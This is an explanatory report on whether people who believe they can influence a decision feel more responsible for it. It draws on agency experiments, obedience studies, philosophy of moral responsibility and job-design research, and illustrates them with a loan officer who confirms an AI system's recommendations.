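# Why people accept responsibility for decisions they can influence, and what this means for work with AI

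## What do agency, responsibility and accountability mean?

People who believe they could have changed a decision tend to feel more responsible for its outcome. Psychologists have studied this in laboratories and workplaces, and philosophers have argued for much longer about whether responsibility requires control. The subject now has practical importance because many organisations let an AI system recommend a decision and leave a person to confirm or reject it.

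Suppose an AI system at a bank scores a loan application and recommends refusal. The loan officer reads the summary, sees nothing odd and clicks to confirm. Weeks later, the bank discovers that the system had attached a stranger's unpaid debt to the applicant's file. The refusal was wrong, and the applicant has meanwhile lost the flat she meant to buy.

Calling the officer "responsible" could mean at least five things. Perceived influence is her belief that she can change the decision or its outcome through what she does or says. It may be based on decision control, the power to determine or change the decision, or only on voice, the chance to state her view before someone else decides. Causal responsibility is how much she actually contributed to the refusal, which some researchers have tried to calculate with a formula. Felt responsibility is her own judgement that she should answer for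 the refusal. It is similar to psychological ownership, the feeling that a piece of work or a decision is one's own, but an officer can regard a file as hers without feeling answerable for the bank's decision on it. Accountability is her obligation to explain and justify the decision to someone who can reward or penalise her. Blame is other people's judgement that she is at fault.

Small changes to the case pull each pair apart. "Overrule" here means to decide against the system's recommendation, with effect.

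| Present | Absent | How the case would run |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived influence | Causal responsibility | The officer believes that she can overrule the system, but the software discards her entry. |
| Perceived influence | Felt responsibility | She knows that she could have overruled it, and thinks that checking debts was the data team's job. |
| Perceived influence | Accountability | She could have overruled it, and nobody at the bank ever reviews refusals. |
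| Perceived influence | Blame | She could have overruled it, and the applicant never learns that a person saw the file. |
| Causal responsibility | Felt responsibility | Her click decided the matter, but she took it for a formality. |
| Accountability | Causal responsibility | A manager who was on leave that week must explain the refusal to the regulator. |
| Blame | Causal responsibility | The applicant blames the officer, who opened the file after an automatic refusal had gone out. |
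| Felt responsibility | Accountability | She has left the bank, owes nobody an explanation and still thinks of the refusal as hers. |
| Felt responsibility | Blame | Her colleagues say that anyone would have confirmed it, and she does not accept the excuse. |
| Accountability | Blame | She explains the file to an auditor, who concludes that she did her job properly. |

The law sometimes holds people responsible when they have done nothing that people would ordinarily call wrong. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) gives the example of a food-plant manager who follows every safety precaution but is still legally responsible for tainted meat under strict liability.

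Blame is also a poor guide to what a person controlled. In Alicke's model, observers consider whether someone acted freely, how much the action contributed to the harm, and whether the person wanted and foresaw the result. The loan officer clicked freely and contributed to the wrongful refusal, but neither wanted nor foresaw it. Observers also react emotionally to the harm and the people involved, and Alicke argues that a hostile reaction leads them to exaggerate the person's control to justify the blame. If he is right, the applicant's anger can lead her to overestimate how much the officer could have done.

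### The claim as a chain

The claim under test is that people who believe they can influence a decision feel more responsible for it, which makes them more willing to accept accountability and so changes how they act. At the bank, an officer who believes her decision counts would feel responsible for the refusal, be ready to defend it, and therefore open the debt record before clicking.

To show that perceived influence raises felt responsibility, researchers have to change how much influence people believe they have and keep everything else the same. Comparing senior staff with junior staff does not isolate this belief, because senior staff also know more, do more and have more real power. A pseudo-choice allows a cleaner test. It gives people options that cannot change the outcome, so their belief in their influence can vary while their actual influence stays at zero.

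Studies need to measure willingness to accept accountability separately from feeling responsible and being held accountable, because people who feel responsible can still avoid scrutiny, and an employer can hold people accountable who don't feel responsible. A good test gives people a real chance to decline, for instance by asking whether they will sign the decision or submit it to review.

A questionnaire is not enough to test the step to conduct. Researchers also have to record which files the officer opened and which recommendations she overruled, and compare her decisions with the right answers, because an officer who overrules more often may be wrong more often.

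Even if every link holds, the correlation between perceived influence and conduct can be weak. Suppose that the four steps affect one another only in sequence and linearly, and that each neighbouring pair correlates at 0.5, which would be a strong result in this field. The correlation between perceived influence and conduct is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125. Perceived influence may also affect conduct without a feeling of responsibility. An officer who believes that her entry counts has a reason to check the file whether or not she feels responsible for it, so a link between perceived influence and careful checking would not show that responsibility played a part.

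### Feeling and judging that one did it

Much of the laboratory work is on the first link, and it concerns the sense of agency, which is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events. *The experience of agency* (Synofzik and colleagues, 2013) divides this sense into two levels. In the feeling of agency, a person registers automatically, without reasoning, that they are the agent. The judgement of agency is a belief about who did something, and it draws on the feeling as well as context, background beliefs and social norms.

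An example from *From Freedom From to Freedom To* shows why the difference matters. A member of a firing squad knows that he pulled the trigger, but may be unsure whether his bullet hit the prisoner or whether his rifle held a blank. Similarly, the loan officer knows that she clicked, but she has to use what she knows about the software and the bank's usual practices to work out whether her click caused the refusal.

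*Something from nothing* (Weller, Schwarz and colleagues, 2020) found in three experiments that people can also have a vivid sense of agency over events caused by their deliberate choice not to act. An officer who lets an automatic refusal stand may therefore feel that the refusal was her doing, provided she chose to leave it alone and did not just fail to look.

Agency is not the same as felt responsibility. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021) separates three questions that researchers often treat as one: whether a person caused an event, controlled it, or is responsible for it. Someone wobbling on an unfamiliar bicycle knows they are causing the movement but feels little control over it. When one study reports that "agency" rose and another that it did not, it therefore matters how the researchers worded the question.

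### Three kinds of measure

The simplest measure is to ask people to rate how far they caused, controlled or feel responsible for a result. These ratings are the only direct evidence of felt responsibility, because it is a judgement people make about themselves. They are also easy to distort. Participants may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, and *The Interplay Between Affective Processing and Sense of Agency During Action Regulation* identifies hindsight bias as another possible source of distortion. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* raises the concern that asking about the experience may even alter it.

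Intentional binding was meant to avoid the problem. It is the finding that an action and its effect seem closer together in time when the action is voluntary. *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002) first reported it. Nine participants watched a hand circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and said where it was when an event occurred. In baseline blocks, they either pressed a key with no tone following or heard a tone by itself. In other blocks, the key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later. The measure of binding is the change in a participant's timing error from the baseline block to the block with both events.

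When people pressed the key themselves, the press seemed to come 15 milliseconds later than at baseline and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier, so the interval seemed 61 milliseconds shorter. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made the hand twitch involuntarily, the twitch seemed 27 milliseconds earlier and the tone 31 milliseconds later, so the interval seemed 58 milliseconds longer. Many later experiments ask people to estimate the interval directly instead of using a clock. This is quicker, but it cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the effect has shifted.

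Binding is an attractive measure because participants do not know what their answers reveal, but researchers are not entirely sure either. Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, objected that studies usually compare a condition in which people move with one in which they sit still, and movement alone can alter the perception of time. They had participants press a key and see a colour change in both conditions, but in one the colours had already been changing, so the last change seemed certain to happen anyway. Participants felt responsible only when their key press seemed to produce the change, yet binding did not differ between the conditions.

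*Intentional binding* (Wiesing and Zimmermann, 2024) points the opposite way. It reports a failed attempt to repeat a virtual-reality experiment in which watching a virtual hand press a button had produced as much binding as pressing it. In the paper's first experiment, people judged the interval to last 271 milliseconds on average when they pressed the button themselves and 335 when they watched, as one would expect if intention mattered. Two later papers again count against a role for intention. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) found no overall difference in binding between acting alone, with a computer and with another person, and concluded that binding mainly tracks how predictable a movement is. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) found no binding at all, and at longer delays the judged interval shrank more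 for passive movements than for active ones.

Averages also hide much variation. According to the conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, the action or the effect shifted in the wrong direction for 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) found that binding correlated neither with people's ratings nor with the other common indirect measure, the dulling of sensations that people cause themselves. A result based on binding alone, including some from Emilie Caspar's experiments on coercion, is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone feels responsible.

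Binding also weakens as the delay between action and outcome grows. In a second experiment by Haggard and colleagues, with delays of fixed length, the shift in the tone's perceived time fell from 97 milliseconds at a delay of 250 milliseconds to 11 at a delay of 650. A loan refusal takes days to reach the applicant, so whatever binding measures, it can hardly extend from the click to that outcome.

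Ratings and binding can give different results within a single task, as they did in a recent experiment that resembles the officer's situation. In *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026) built a small game in which a computer acted on a person's instruction. Participants pressed an arrow key to tell the computer to go left or right, or the space bar to leave the direction to chance. The computer spoke the direction, and a character moved to win or lose points. The 47 participants included in the analysis mostly judged that they had caused the movement when they had picked the direction, and that they had not when they had left it to chance, even if the character won points. Their time estimates did not show this difference. Didion and colleagues infer that people had no immediate feeling of agency over the movement in either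 case.

That inference is less certain than the finding about ratings, because the experiment had no condition in which people merely watched. *The sense of agency in near and far space* (2026) points out that an error in estimating time counts as binding only when compared with a proper baseline. Even so, making a specific choice changed people's judgements but not their sense of time. For the loan officer, the judgement is what matters, because she will have to answer for the refusal long after any feeling from the click has gone.

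The remaining kind of evidence is conduct, which is what an employer cares about. In *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. They recorded how thoroughly people examined job applications that an AI-based system had already ranked. Participants who had been warned about possible system errors checked more, but those who had been told that the decision was their responsibility did not.

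Behaviour is harder to dismiss as politeness to the experimenter than reported feelings are, but its causes can't be identified from behaviour alone. The reminder may have failed to make anyone feel more responsible, or people may have felt more responsible and still seen no reason to doubt the ranking. A study has to measure both feelings and behaviour to distinguish between these explanations.

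### Does responsibility require control?

A moral claim underlies the psychological one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls it the Control Principle, under which we may judge people morally only to the extent that what we judge them for depends on factors under their control. Most people accept this principle when they hear it but then don't apply it. Suppose two officers each confirm a refusal with equal care, but one of the files contains a hidden error. Only the officer who handled that file faces an angry applicant, although neither had any control over which file she received.

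A related principle holds that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. Until about fifty years ago, philosophers on both sides of the debate about determinism usually took this for granted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*. Frankfurt (1969) offered a counterexample in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal this. He waits, ready to force Jones to act if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems exactly as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there.

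In the bank example, software could play Black's role by restoring the refusal if the officer moved to approve the loan. She never does, because she agrees with the refusal. Although she could not have changed the outcome, "the system would have refused anyway" still sounds like a poor excuse. It would be a better excuse if she had known about the software and had confirmed the refusal only because resistance was useless. Frankfurt's argument covers circumstances that make an action unavoidable without bringing it about, but in this second version the circumstances do bring about her confirmation.

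Philosophers disagree about what this example shows. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* sets out one reply, that Black needs some early sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different sign. Jones therefore still has a slight alternative, a "flicker of freedom". Others accept the example but limit what follows from it. Fischer (1982), in *Responsibility and Control*, argues that responsibility may be incompatible with determinism even if it does not require control.

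Experiments on loan officers will not settle that dispute. This report is mainly about what people feel and do when they believe they had a say, which does not determine what they deserve. An officer can feel guilty about a refusal she had no power to stop, or feel no guilt about one she should have caught.

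## Does a free choice make people feel more responsible than an order?

The simplest way to test whether influence raises felt responsibility is to let people choose in one condition and give them orders in another. In Stanley Milgram's famous obedience research, first published in 1963, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks, and many complied. But the stranger was an actor who felt nothing, and some volunteers may have suspected it. Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) set up a similar situation with real harm in *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*.

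The participants were women students, in pairs who did not know each other. The two sat face to face with a keyboard between them, one as "agent" and the other as "victim", and swapped roles halfway through. On each trial the agent pressed one of two keys. For some pairs, the first key moved five pence from the victim's money to the agent's. For other pairs, it earned the agent five pence and gave the victim a painful electric shock that made her hand twitch. The second key did no harm and earned nothing.

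In the free-choice condition, the experimenter told the agent that the decision was entirely hers and then looked elsewhere. In the orders condition, the experimenter stood next to her, watched her and told her before each trial whether to inflict the harm. A tone followed every key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated this delay as a measure of intentional binding. In two control conditions with nothing at stake, the agent either pressed a key whenever she liked or had her finger pushed down by the experimenter.

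In the first experiment, the women took money on an average of 34 of 60 free trials and gave shocks on 31. Their estimates of the delay averaged 370 milliseconds after free choices and 437 under orders. The estimates under orders did not differ reliably from those made when the finger was pushed. The difference between free choices and orders was about the same whether or not the agent did harm on a given trial.

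The second experiment used only shocks, and its analysis included 20 women. Afterwards, they rated how responsible they had felt in each condition, from 0 to 100.

| What the agent did | Mean rated responsibility |
|---|---|
| Chose freely whether to give a shock | 87 |
| Pressed a key with nothing at stake | 56 |
| Followed an order to give or withhold a shock | 35 |
| Had her finger pushed down by the experimenter | 18 |

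Orders lowered the rating by 52 points, a very large drop, but did not remove felt responsibility. The baseline should probably be 18 points rather than zero, since the women gave themselves that rating even for a movement somebody else had made. Their rating was about 17 points above that baseline when they followed an order, compared with 69 when they chose freely. "I was only obeying orders" describes a real change in how these women saw their part in the harm, but they still thought they had played a part.

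The sample was only twenty women, and they rated all four conditions in one questionnaire at the end, which made the contrast between choosing and obeying hard to miss. After hurting a partner for five pence, they may also have preferred to hold the experimenter responsible. Agents who obeyed also had an experimenter standing over them, unlike those who chose freely, so the ratings reflect both the order and the pressure that usually comes with one.

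Caspar and colleagues used time estimates and recordings of brain activity because they wanted measures that people can't easily adjust to make themselves look better. The brain's early response to the tone was weaker under orders than after a free choice, but it was also weaker under orders than when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger. The second result is hard to explain if the response tracks agency, because the same women felt more responsible when they obeyed than when someone else moved their finger.

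### Later experiments and the trouble with binding

In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, a brain-imaging study from 2021, Caspar's team matched the conditions more closely. A recorded voice, which participants believed was live, told them to give a shock, not to give one, or to decide for themselves. Both keys worked on every trial, so anyone could disobey, and the 25 people in the scanner disobeyed an average of 1.4 of the 48 orders. Participants rated their responsibility after each block of trials instead of once at the end.

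Felt responsibility again fell sharply under orders, from 855 to 316 on the study's own scale in the scanner, and from 915 to 349 among the partners who did the task outside it. If zero is the bottom of that scale, people under orders felt 37 or 38 per cent as much responsibility as when they chose freely, compared with 40 per cent in 2016. The effect on binding was much less consistent. Orders made no difference to it on average in the scanner and reduced it by 16 milliseconds outside, compared with 67 milliseconds in the first experiment of 2016.

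People who kept more of their sense of agency under orders tended to show more activity in the medial frontal gyrus, a region towards the front of the brain. Responsibility ratings had a similar association with activity in this region. These findings are worth following up but preliminary, because the sample was only 25 people.

*Neural correlates of the sense of agency* (2025) compared civilians with military officer cadets, who might differ because obeying and commanding are part of their work. Participants were tested as agents and as commanders. Binding was weaker under orders in both roles, and the brain activity associated with it did not differ reliably between cadets and civilians. If binding measures agency, that would suggest that military training has little effect on the process.

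Whether it does is disputed. Wiesing and Zimmermann could not replicate the virtual-reality experiment in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, a 2019 study led by Keisuke Suzuki and Warrick Roseboom. The team's 2019 NeuroBanter blog post of the same name gives the rival explanation. When people infer that two events have a common cause, they perceive them as closer together in time, whether or not anybody intended anything. *A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* models a similar idea mathematically. Once people judge that one event caused another, their estimate of the time between the two moves towards the interval they expected.

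*The developmental profile of temporal binding* supports this view only in part. The delay between two events seemed shortest to participants when they caused the second event themselves, longer when an experimenter caused it, and longest when the events were unrelated.

Caspar's team replies that the participant's own key press caused the tone whether the choice was ordered or free, so an inference about causes should have produced equal binding in both conditions. That is fair, but it doesn't identify what lengthened the estimates in 2016. The experimenter standing at the participant's shoulder is an obvious candidate, and the effect shrank when a recorded voice replaced her, though other things changed as well. The claim that orders reduce felt responsibility therefore depends on the ratings, which fell by a similar proportion in all three samples.

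### Choosing and making a difference

In these experiments, an agent who chose freely both picked an option and, by picking it, determined whether her partner got hurt. Gural's doctoral thesis, *Choice Making and Difference Making in the Perception of Control* (2000), separated the two.

She asked 291 students to imagine themselves in one of three mishaps. In one story, the student notices that an oak next to the garage is leaning and wonders whether to prop it up today or tomorrow. In the free-choice versions, the student puts it off to run some errands. In the restricted versions, the student has to put it off because the law requires them to appear for jury duty. The next morning, heavy wind wrecks the garage. In half the versions, the wind blows the tree over, so propping it up a day earlier would have saved the garage. In the other half, the wind tears off large branches, which would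 have wrecked the garage even if the tree had been propped up. The other two stories were about losing money and missing a place on a course needed for graduation.

The students noticed both differences. They then rated how responsible they would be for the loss, on a seven-point scale.

| Story | Free choice, action mattered | Free choice, action did not matter | No choice, action mattered | No choice, action did not matter |
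|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funds | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| Course | 4.5 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Tree | 3.6 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |

With the three stories weighted equally, felt responsibility was about 1.1 points higher when the action made a difference and about 0.3 points higher when it was freely chosen. Gural tested all her ratings of the loss together and found a clear effect of making a difference but none of choice. Students also blamed both their behaviour and their character more when their action had made a difference, whether or not they had chosen it. Onlookers might assign blame differently, but Gural did not test that.

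These results don't rule out an effect of choice, because each cell of the table holds only about 24 students. In the course story, when the action mattered, students who had chosen freely rated their responsibility at 4.5 and those without a choice at 2.9. The difference could be chance, or a real effect that the overall test was not sensitive enough to detect. The funds story fits neither pattern well. The students also only read about a wrecked garage, and people who had actually lost one might respond differently.

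Experiments with real tasks support Gural's finding about control. In one that she describes, by Nickels and colleagues (1992), everyone picked a card, but the pick affected what people received in only some of the groups. Those groups felt more in control. In another, by Tafarodi and colleagues, readers who chose names for the characters in a short story felt more control over the task than readers without a choice, but only if the story used the names they chose. Neither result is about responsibility, although judgements of control and responsibility were closely correlated (0.62) among Gural's students.

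Choice mattered a great deal in Caspar's laboratory but little in Gural's stories. A likely reason is that an order involves another person who has decided on the harm. Someone who obeys an experimenter can attribute part of the responsibility to her. Jury duty keeps the homeowner away from the tree, but the court never decided to wreck the garage, so the homeowner has nobody to share the responsibility with. Neither researcher tested this explanation, but experiments in which an AI system restricts people's choices come closer to testing it.

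### Why choosing might add responsibility

People may judge their responsibility by reasoning backwards from the outcome. Someone who could have acted differently can imagine doing so, and if the imagined outcome is better, the bad one seems like their own doing. Gural's results fit this account. Students could always imagine going out to the tree a day earlier, but when the branches would have crushed the garage anyway, the imagined outcome was just as bad.

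However, having an alternative is not enough to make people feel responsible. In *The obedient mind*, participants under orders had a working "no shock" key on every trial and still felt much less responsible. Perhaps they did not see disobeying as an option. If an employer gives staff a formal right to reject recommendations, they could also feel less responsible if they see rejecting one as disobedience.

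Foreseeability is another possible explanation. Gural describes a scheme by Shaver (1985) in which people first establish that someone caused a harm, then ask how aware that person was of the likely consequences, and then decide on blame. If a homeowner rewires the basement badly and the house burns down, how much people blame him depends partly on whether he knew that faulty wiring can start a fire.

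Foreseeability surely affects everyday judgements, but it can't explain Caspar's results, because agents under orders knew what each key would do just as well as agents who chose. It can't explain Gural's results either, because nobody in the story could tell beforehand whether the wind would bring down the tree or only its branches. Students still held themselves more responsible when the tree fell, so moral luck also affects how people judge themselves.

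Knowledge may also matter by making a choice worth having. Paterson and Neufeld (1995), cited by Gural, found that choosing raised people's sense of control only when they had information to base the choice on. A loan officer who has a "reject" button but can't see the debt record is in much the same position as the people who chose without information.

The theory of cognitive dissonance offers another explanation. It holds that people feel discomfort when their conduct conflicts with their beliefs, and may change the beliefs to relieve it. In a 1984 revision of the theory, Joel Cooper and Russell Fazio argued that the discomfort depends on feeling responsible for an unwanted consequence, and that people feel responsible when they acted freely and could have foreseen it. People following an order have an excuse, so they feel less discomfort. Researchers use similar reasoning to explain escalation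 of commitment, in which people put more money into a failing project they chose themselves.

Psychologists often test cognitive dissonance theory by having people write an essay against their own views. In *When replication fails*, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) describe the prediction that people will feel more dissonance, and change their attitudes more, if they write the essay under high choice rather than low choice. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. Participants argued against their own views under either high or low choice, or wrote a neutral essay under high choice. Those who argued against their own views differed in attitude from those who wrote the neutral essay, but their attitudes did not differ significantly between high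 and low choice.

Critics replied that attitude change depends on how free people felt, and that writers who reported a lot of freedom did change their attitudes to match the essay. This is a reasonable defence of the theory but weak evidence for it, because people were not randomly assigned to feel free. Those who objected least to the essay's position may have felt freest about writing it, and they would also have found that position easiest to adopt.

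The failed replication does not rule out that a free choice makes people feel more responsible. In Cooper and Fazio's account, felt responsibility comes before the change of attitude and helps to cause it. The 39 laboratories tested for the change of attitude, so high choice could have raised felt responsibility without changing attitudes. The replication does undermine the idea that presenting a task as voluntary reliably changes what people think afterwards. An employer should not count on winning staff over to a decision by telling them that they were free to object.

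### Choices that change nothing

In 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, Klusowski, Small and Simmons found no evidence that choice causes an illusion of control (*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*). They had expected the effect to be robust. Psychologists have long believed that choosing creates this illusion, so that even a pseudo-choice would make people feel in charge. The belief goes back to Ellen Langer, who reported in 1975 that people who had picked their own lottery ticket were more reluctant to sell or exchange it than people who had been handed one.

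Langer's result has more ordinary explanations. Her tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people may have liked the one they picked, or feared that it would win after they gave it away. Klusowski and colleagues therefore tested whether choosing made people think they were more likely to win. In their first experiment, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random. Those who chose rated their chances of winning at 5.49 on a nine-point scale, and the others rated theirs at 5.45. In another experiment, people could bet up to 50 cents on a number, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 21 cents on average.

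People did bet more when choosing gave them real control. When each of the six numbers had a 35 per cent chance of winning, choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents. When the chances ranged from 10 to 60 per cent depending on the number, so that choosing was useful, choosers bet 25 cents and non-choosers 20.

In four experiments, people who chose a box that might hold a prize rated their chances of winning slightly higher than people who were given a random box. With three boxes, choosers put their chances at 35.6 per cent and the others put theirs at 32.1. Klusowski and colleagues traced this difference to a minority who think some boxes are luckier than others. These people take the box they think is lucky when they can choose, and usually miss it when they are given one at random. A third of people in one experiment and a quarter in another gave the boxes unequal odds before any choice,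 despite reading that all boxes had the same chance. Choosing did not raise the odds that people gave to their favourite.

These experiments measured how likely people thought they were to get a good result, not how responsible they felt for a bad one. Someone may know that her lottery numbers are no better than anyone else's and still blame herself for picking them. The findings make it unlikely that a pseudo-choice makes people feel more responsible by leading them to overestimate their influence, but it could still do so in some other way.

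People can feel responsible for results that they did not affect. In an experiment in *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* (Jaquiery and El Zein, 2021), 500 people voted in groups of three on which of two gambles to take. The software had fixed every result in advance, so the votes had no effect on them, but participants believed that one gamble had better odds. One member of the group then received the outcome, either a reward or nothing, and participants rated each member's responsibility for it out of 100.

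On average, people rated their own responsibility at 57. The experiment had no group without a vote, so the vote may not explain this rating. The design does isolate the effect of receiving the outcome, because nobody knew who would receive it until after the vote. People rated themselves at 60 when they received the outcome and 55 when someone else did. They also rated other members as more responsible when those members received the outcome, at 66 compared with 63 for members who received nothing.

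Most of this extra responsibility was credit for rewards. When the outcome was their own, people felt 9 points more responsible for a reward than for getting nothing, but this difference almost disappeared when the outcome went to someone else. Ratings were lower overall when the other two members had outvoted the participant, but they were still higher for the recipient. These effects are small compared with the 52-point difference between free choice and orders. If they carry over to the bank, the loan officer would tend to feel less responsible, because the loan or refusal goes to the applicant.

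### The nursing-home study

In 1976, Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published the best-known study of choice and responsibility outside the laboratory, which they carried out in a nursing home. An administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, and they could choose a plant to look after and an evening to see a film. He told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered the plants. Gural cites the study as linking responsibility to greater happiness and activity.

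The study can show that the treatment as a whole helped the residents, but it can't separate the effect of the choices from that of the speech, because the same residents got both. It also can't show that choosing made anyone feel responsible, since Langer and Rodin made responsibility part of the treatment. Two floors of a nursing home also differ in their nurses and neighbours, which could have affected the results.

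Rotton and Shats (1996) suggested that some of the benefits of choice in earlier studies came from beliefs experimenters had passed on to patients. The administrator's speech could have worked the same way. To find out, researchers would need at least two more groups of residents, one that hears the speech but has nothing to choose, and one that gets the plant and the film without the speech.

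## Does control over their work make employees feel responsible for results?

Employers who want staff to feel responsible often change several things at once, as the nursing-home administrator did. A loan officer who gains the power to set loan terms usually also gets harder cases, more contact with applicants and better information about which loans went bad. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to find out which of these job features make people feel responsible for results.

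The best-known attempt to answer this question is the job characteristics model. *Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) tested it on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven American businesses. The model describes a job by five features. Skill variety is the range of skills the job requires, task identity is how far the employee completes a whole piece of work, and task significance is how much the work affects other people. Autonomy is the freedom to schedule the work and choose how to do it. Feedback is clear information from the work itself about how well the employee is doing.

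In the model, variety, identity and significance make work feel meaningful, autonomy makes employees feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know what the results are. Employees who have all three experiences feel good when they do well and miss that feeling when they do badly, so they have a reason of their own to keep trying. Hackman and Oldham expected such employees to be more motivated and satisfied, do better work and be absent less often.

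Hackman and Oldham thought autonomy would raise felt responsibility because results then depend more on the employee's own decisions than on the boss's instructions or a manual. This is close to the claim that perceived influence raises felt responsibility, but employees can have autonomy over their schedule and methods without control over decisions. A loan officer may plan her own day and check files in any order, yet have no say in who gets a loan. Hackman and Oldham also call felt responsibility "experienced responsibility" and define it as feeling "personally accountable and responsible" for results. Their measure may therefore pick up whether an employee expects to have to answer to someone, as well as whether she judges herself responsible.

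### Does the formula work?

Hackman and Oldham combined the five features into a single number, the motivating potential score:

(skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

Suppose a loan officer rates her job from 1 to 7 on each feature. She gives skill variety 5, task identity 4 and task significance 6, which average 5. With autonomy at 6 and feedback at 5, the score is 5 × 6 × 5, or 150. If the bank then installs software that prescribes every step, and her autonomy falls to 2 while the other ratings stay the same, the score falls to 50. The sum of the five ratings would fall only from 26 to 22.

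If multiplying is right, a job with very little autonomy motivates hardly anyone, however good the feedback is. If adding is right, the bank could make up for the lost autonomy by improving something else.

Hackman and Oldham found that the simple sum correlated slightly more strongly than their own score with motivation (0.51 versus 0.46) and job satisfaction (0.52 versus 0.49). They considered the differences too small to matter in practice and concluded that the results neither refuted their formula nor showed it to be better than simpler ones.

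Multiplying also makes the result depend on where the rating scale starts. If the officer had rated the same job from 0 to 6, every rating would be one point lower, and the loss of autonomy would cut her score from 80 to 16. Her score would fall to a fifth instead of a third, although the job is the same. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean three times the motivation of a score of 50.

### How closely autonomy and responsibility go together

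Hackman and Oldham asked employees about their jobs, their feelings of responsibility, their motivation and their satisfaction. They took absence figures from company records and asked managers to rate each employee's effort and the quality and quantity of their work. The table gives the median correlations across the seven businesses.

| Outcome | Correlation with autonomy | Correlation with felt responsibility |
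|---|---|---|
| Motivation, from the questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| Job satisfaction, from the questionnaire | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Work performance, rated by managers | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Days absent, from company records | −0.24 | −0.16 |

Felt responsibility was strongly correlated with motivation, but this is partly because the two sets of questions overlap. The motivation questions asked employees whether they felt satisfied after doing the job well and unhappy after doing it badly. Someone who did not feel responsible for the work would have little reason to feel either.

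The correlations with performance are much weaker. Autonomy correlated at no more than 0.37 with felt responsibility, which correlated at 0.16 with performance. If autonomy improved performance only by making people feel responsible, the correlation between autonomy and performance should be about 0.37 × 0.16, or 0.06. It was actually 0.19. These are rough numbers from seven businesses, but they suggest that most of the connection between autonomy and performance is due to something other than felt responsibility.

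Autonomy correlated with felt responsibility about as strongly as the other four job features did, with all five correlations between 0.34 and 0.37. When Hackman and Oldham entered all five features into one regression, autonomy had the smallest weight, at 0.14 compared with 0.16 to 0.21 for the others. They treated this as a problem for their model. One explanation they offered is that good jobs tend to be good in several ways, so an autonomy rating partly reflects how complex the job is overall.

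People may also feel responsible because others depend on them, however little freedom they have. Kiggundu (1983), in *Task Interdependence and Job Design*, distinguished responsibility for one's own work from responsibility for the work of people who depend on it. At the bank, a clerk who enters debts by a fixed procedure has almost no autonomy, but she may still feel responsible for what the loan officers do with her entries.

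The connection also seemed to depend on how much employees wanted personal growth. Hackman and Oldham measured this desire by asking people to choose between pairs of imaginary jobs, such as one with important decisions to make and one with pleasant colleagues. Autonomy correlated with felt responsibility at 0.59 among the quarter of employees who most wanted growth, compared with 0.11 among the quarter who wanted it least. This difference would seriously limit the benefit of giving everyone more control, but it may not be real. *The Importance of the Critical Psychological States in the Job Characteristics Model* (Behson, Eddy and Lorenzet, 2000) cites a 1992 study of 6,405 employees by Tiegs, Tetrick and Fried as compelling evidence that the desire for growth makes no significant difference.

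Behson and colleagues combined the 13 studies they could find that had measured the feelings the model places between job features and outcomes such as satisfaction or performance. Most researchers had only correlated the job features with the outcomes. In the combined data, which covered more than 8,000 employees, autonomy correlated with felt responsibility at 0.39, somewhat more strongly than the other four features, which ranged from 0.27 to 0.34.

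Based on their figures, a rough estimate is that felt responsibility could account for about three-quarters of autonomy's link with motivation, a little over a third of its link with job satisfaction and a quarter of its link with satisfaction with opportunities to grow. These estimates assume that autonomy comes first and that felt responsibility is the only step in between. The figure for motivation is probably too high, because the questions about motivation and responsibility overlap.

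Behson and colleagues also compared the full model with a shorter one that left out the feelings. The shorter model fitted the data better on most measures, but the full model explained more of the differences in motivation, 38 per cent compared with 32. The better fit is only weak evidence for the shorter model, because that model had fewer variables to account for.

A much larger review, *Integrating motivational, social, and contextual work design features* (Humphrey, Nahrgang and Morgeson, 2007), found that employees with more autonomy were more satisfied and performed better, while simplified tasks generally went with lower satisfaction and lower performance ratings. The review covered 259 studies and almost 220,000 workers, according to Florida State University's *Working hard or hardly working*. For teams, however, *Putting the Team in the Driver's Seat* (2022) describes earlier findings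 on autonomy and effectiveness as inconsistent.

### Why the surveys cannot settle it

Even in a large sample, a correlation between autonomy and felt responsibility does not show which causes the other. Managers tend to give more freedom to people they trust, and they trust people who already treat results as their own. If a bank let its most conscientious officer approve loans without a second signature, a survey would record high autonomy and high felt responsibility in the same person, but the officer's conscientiousness would have produced both.

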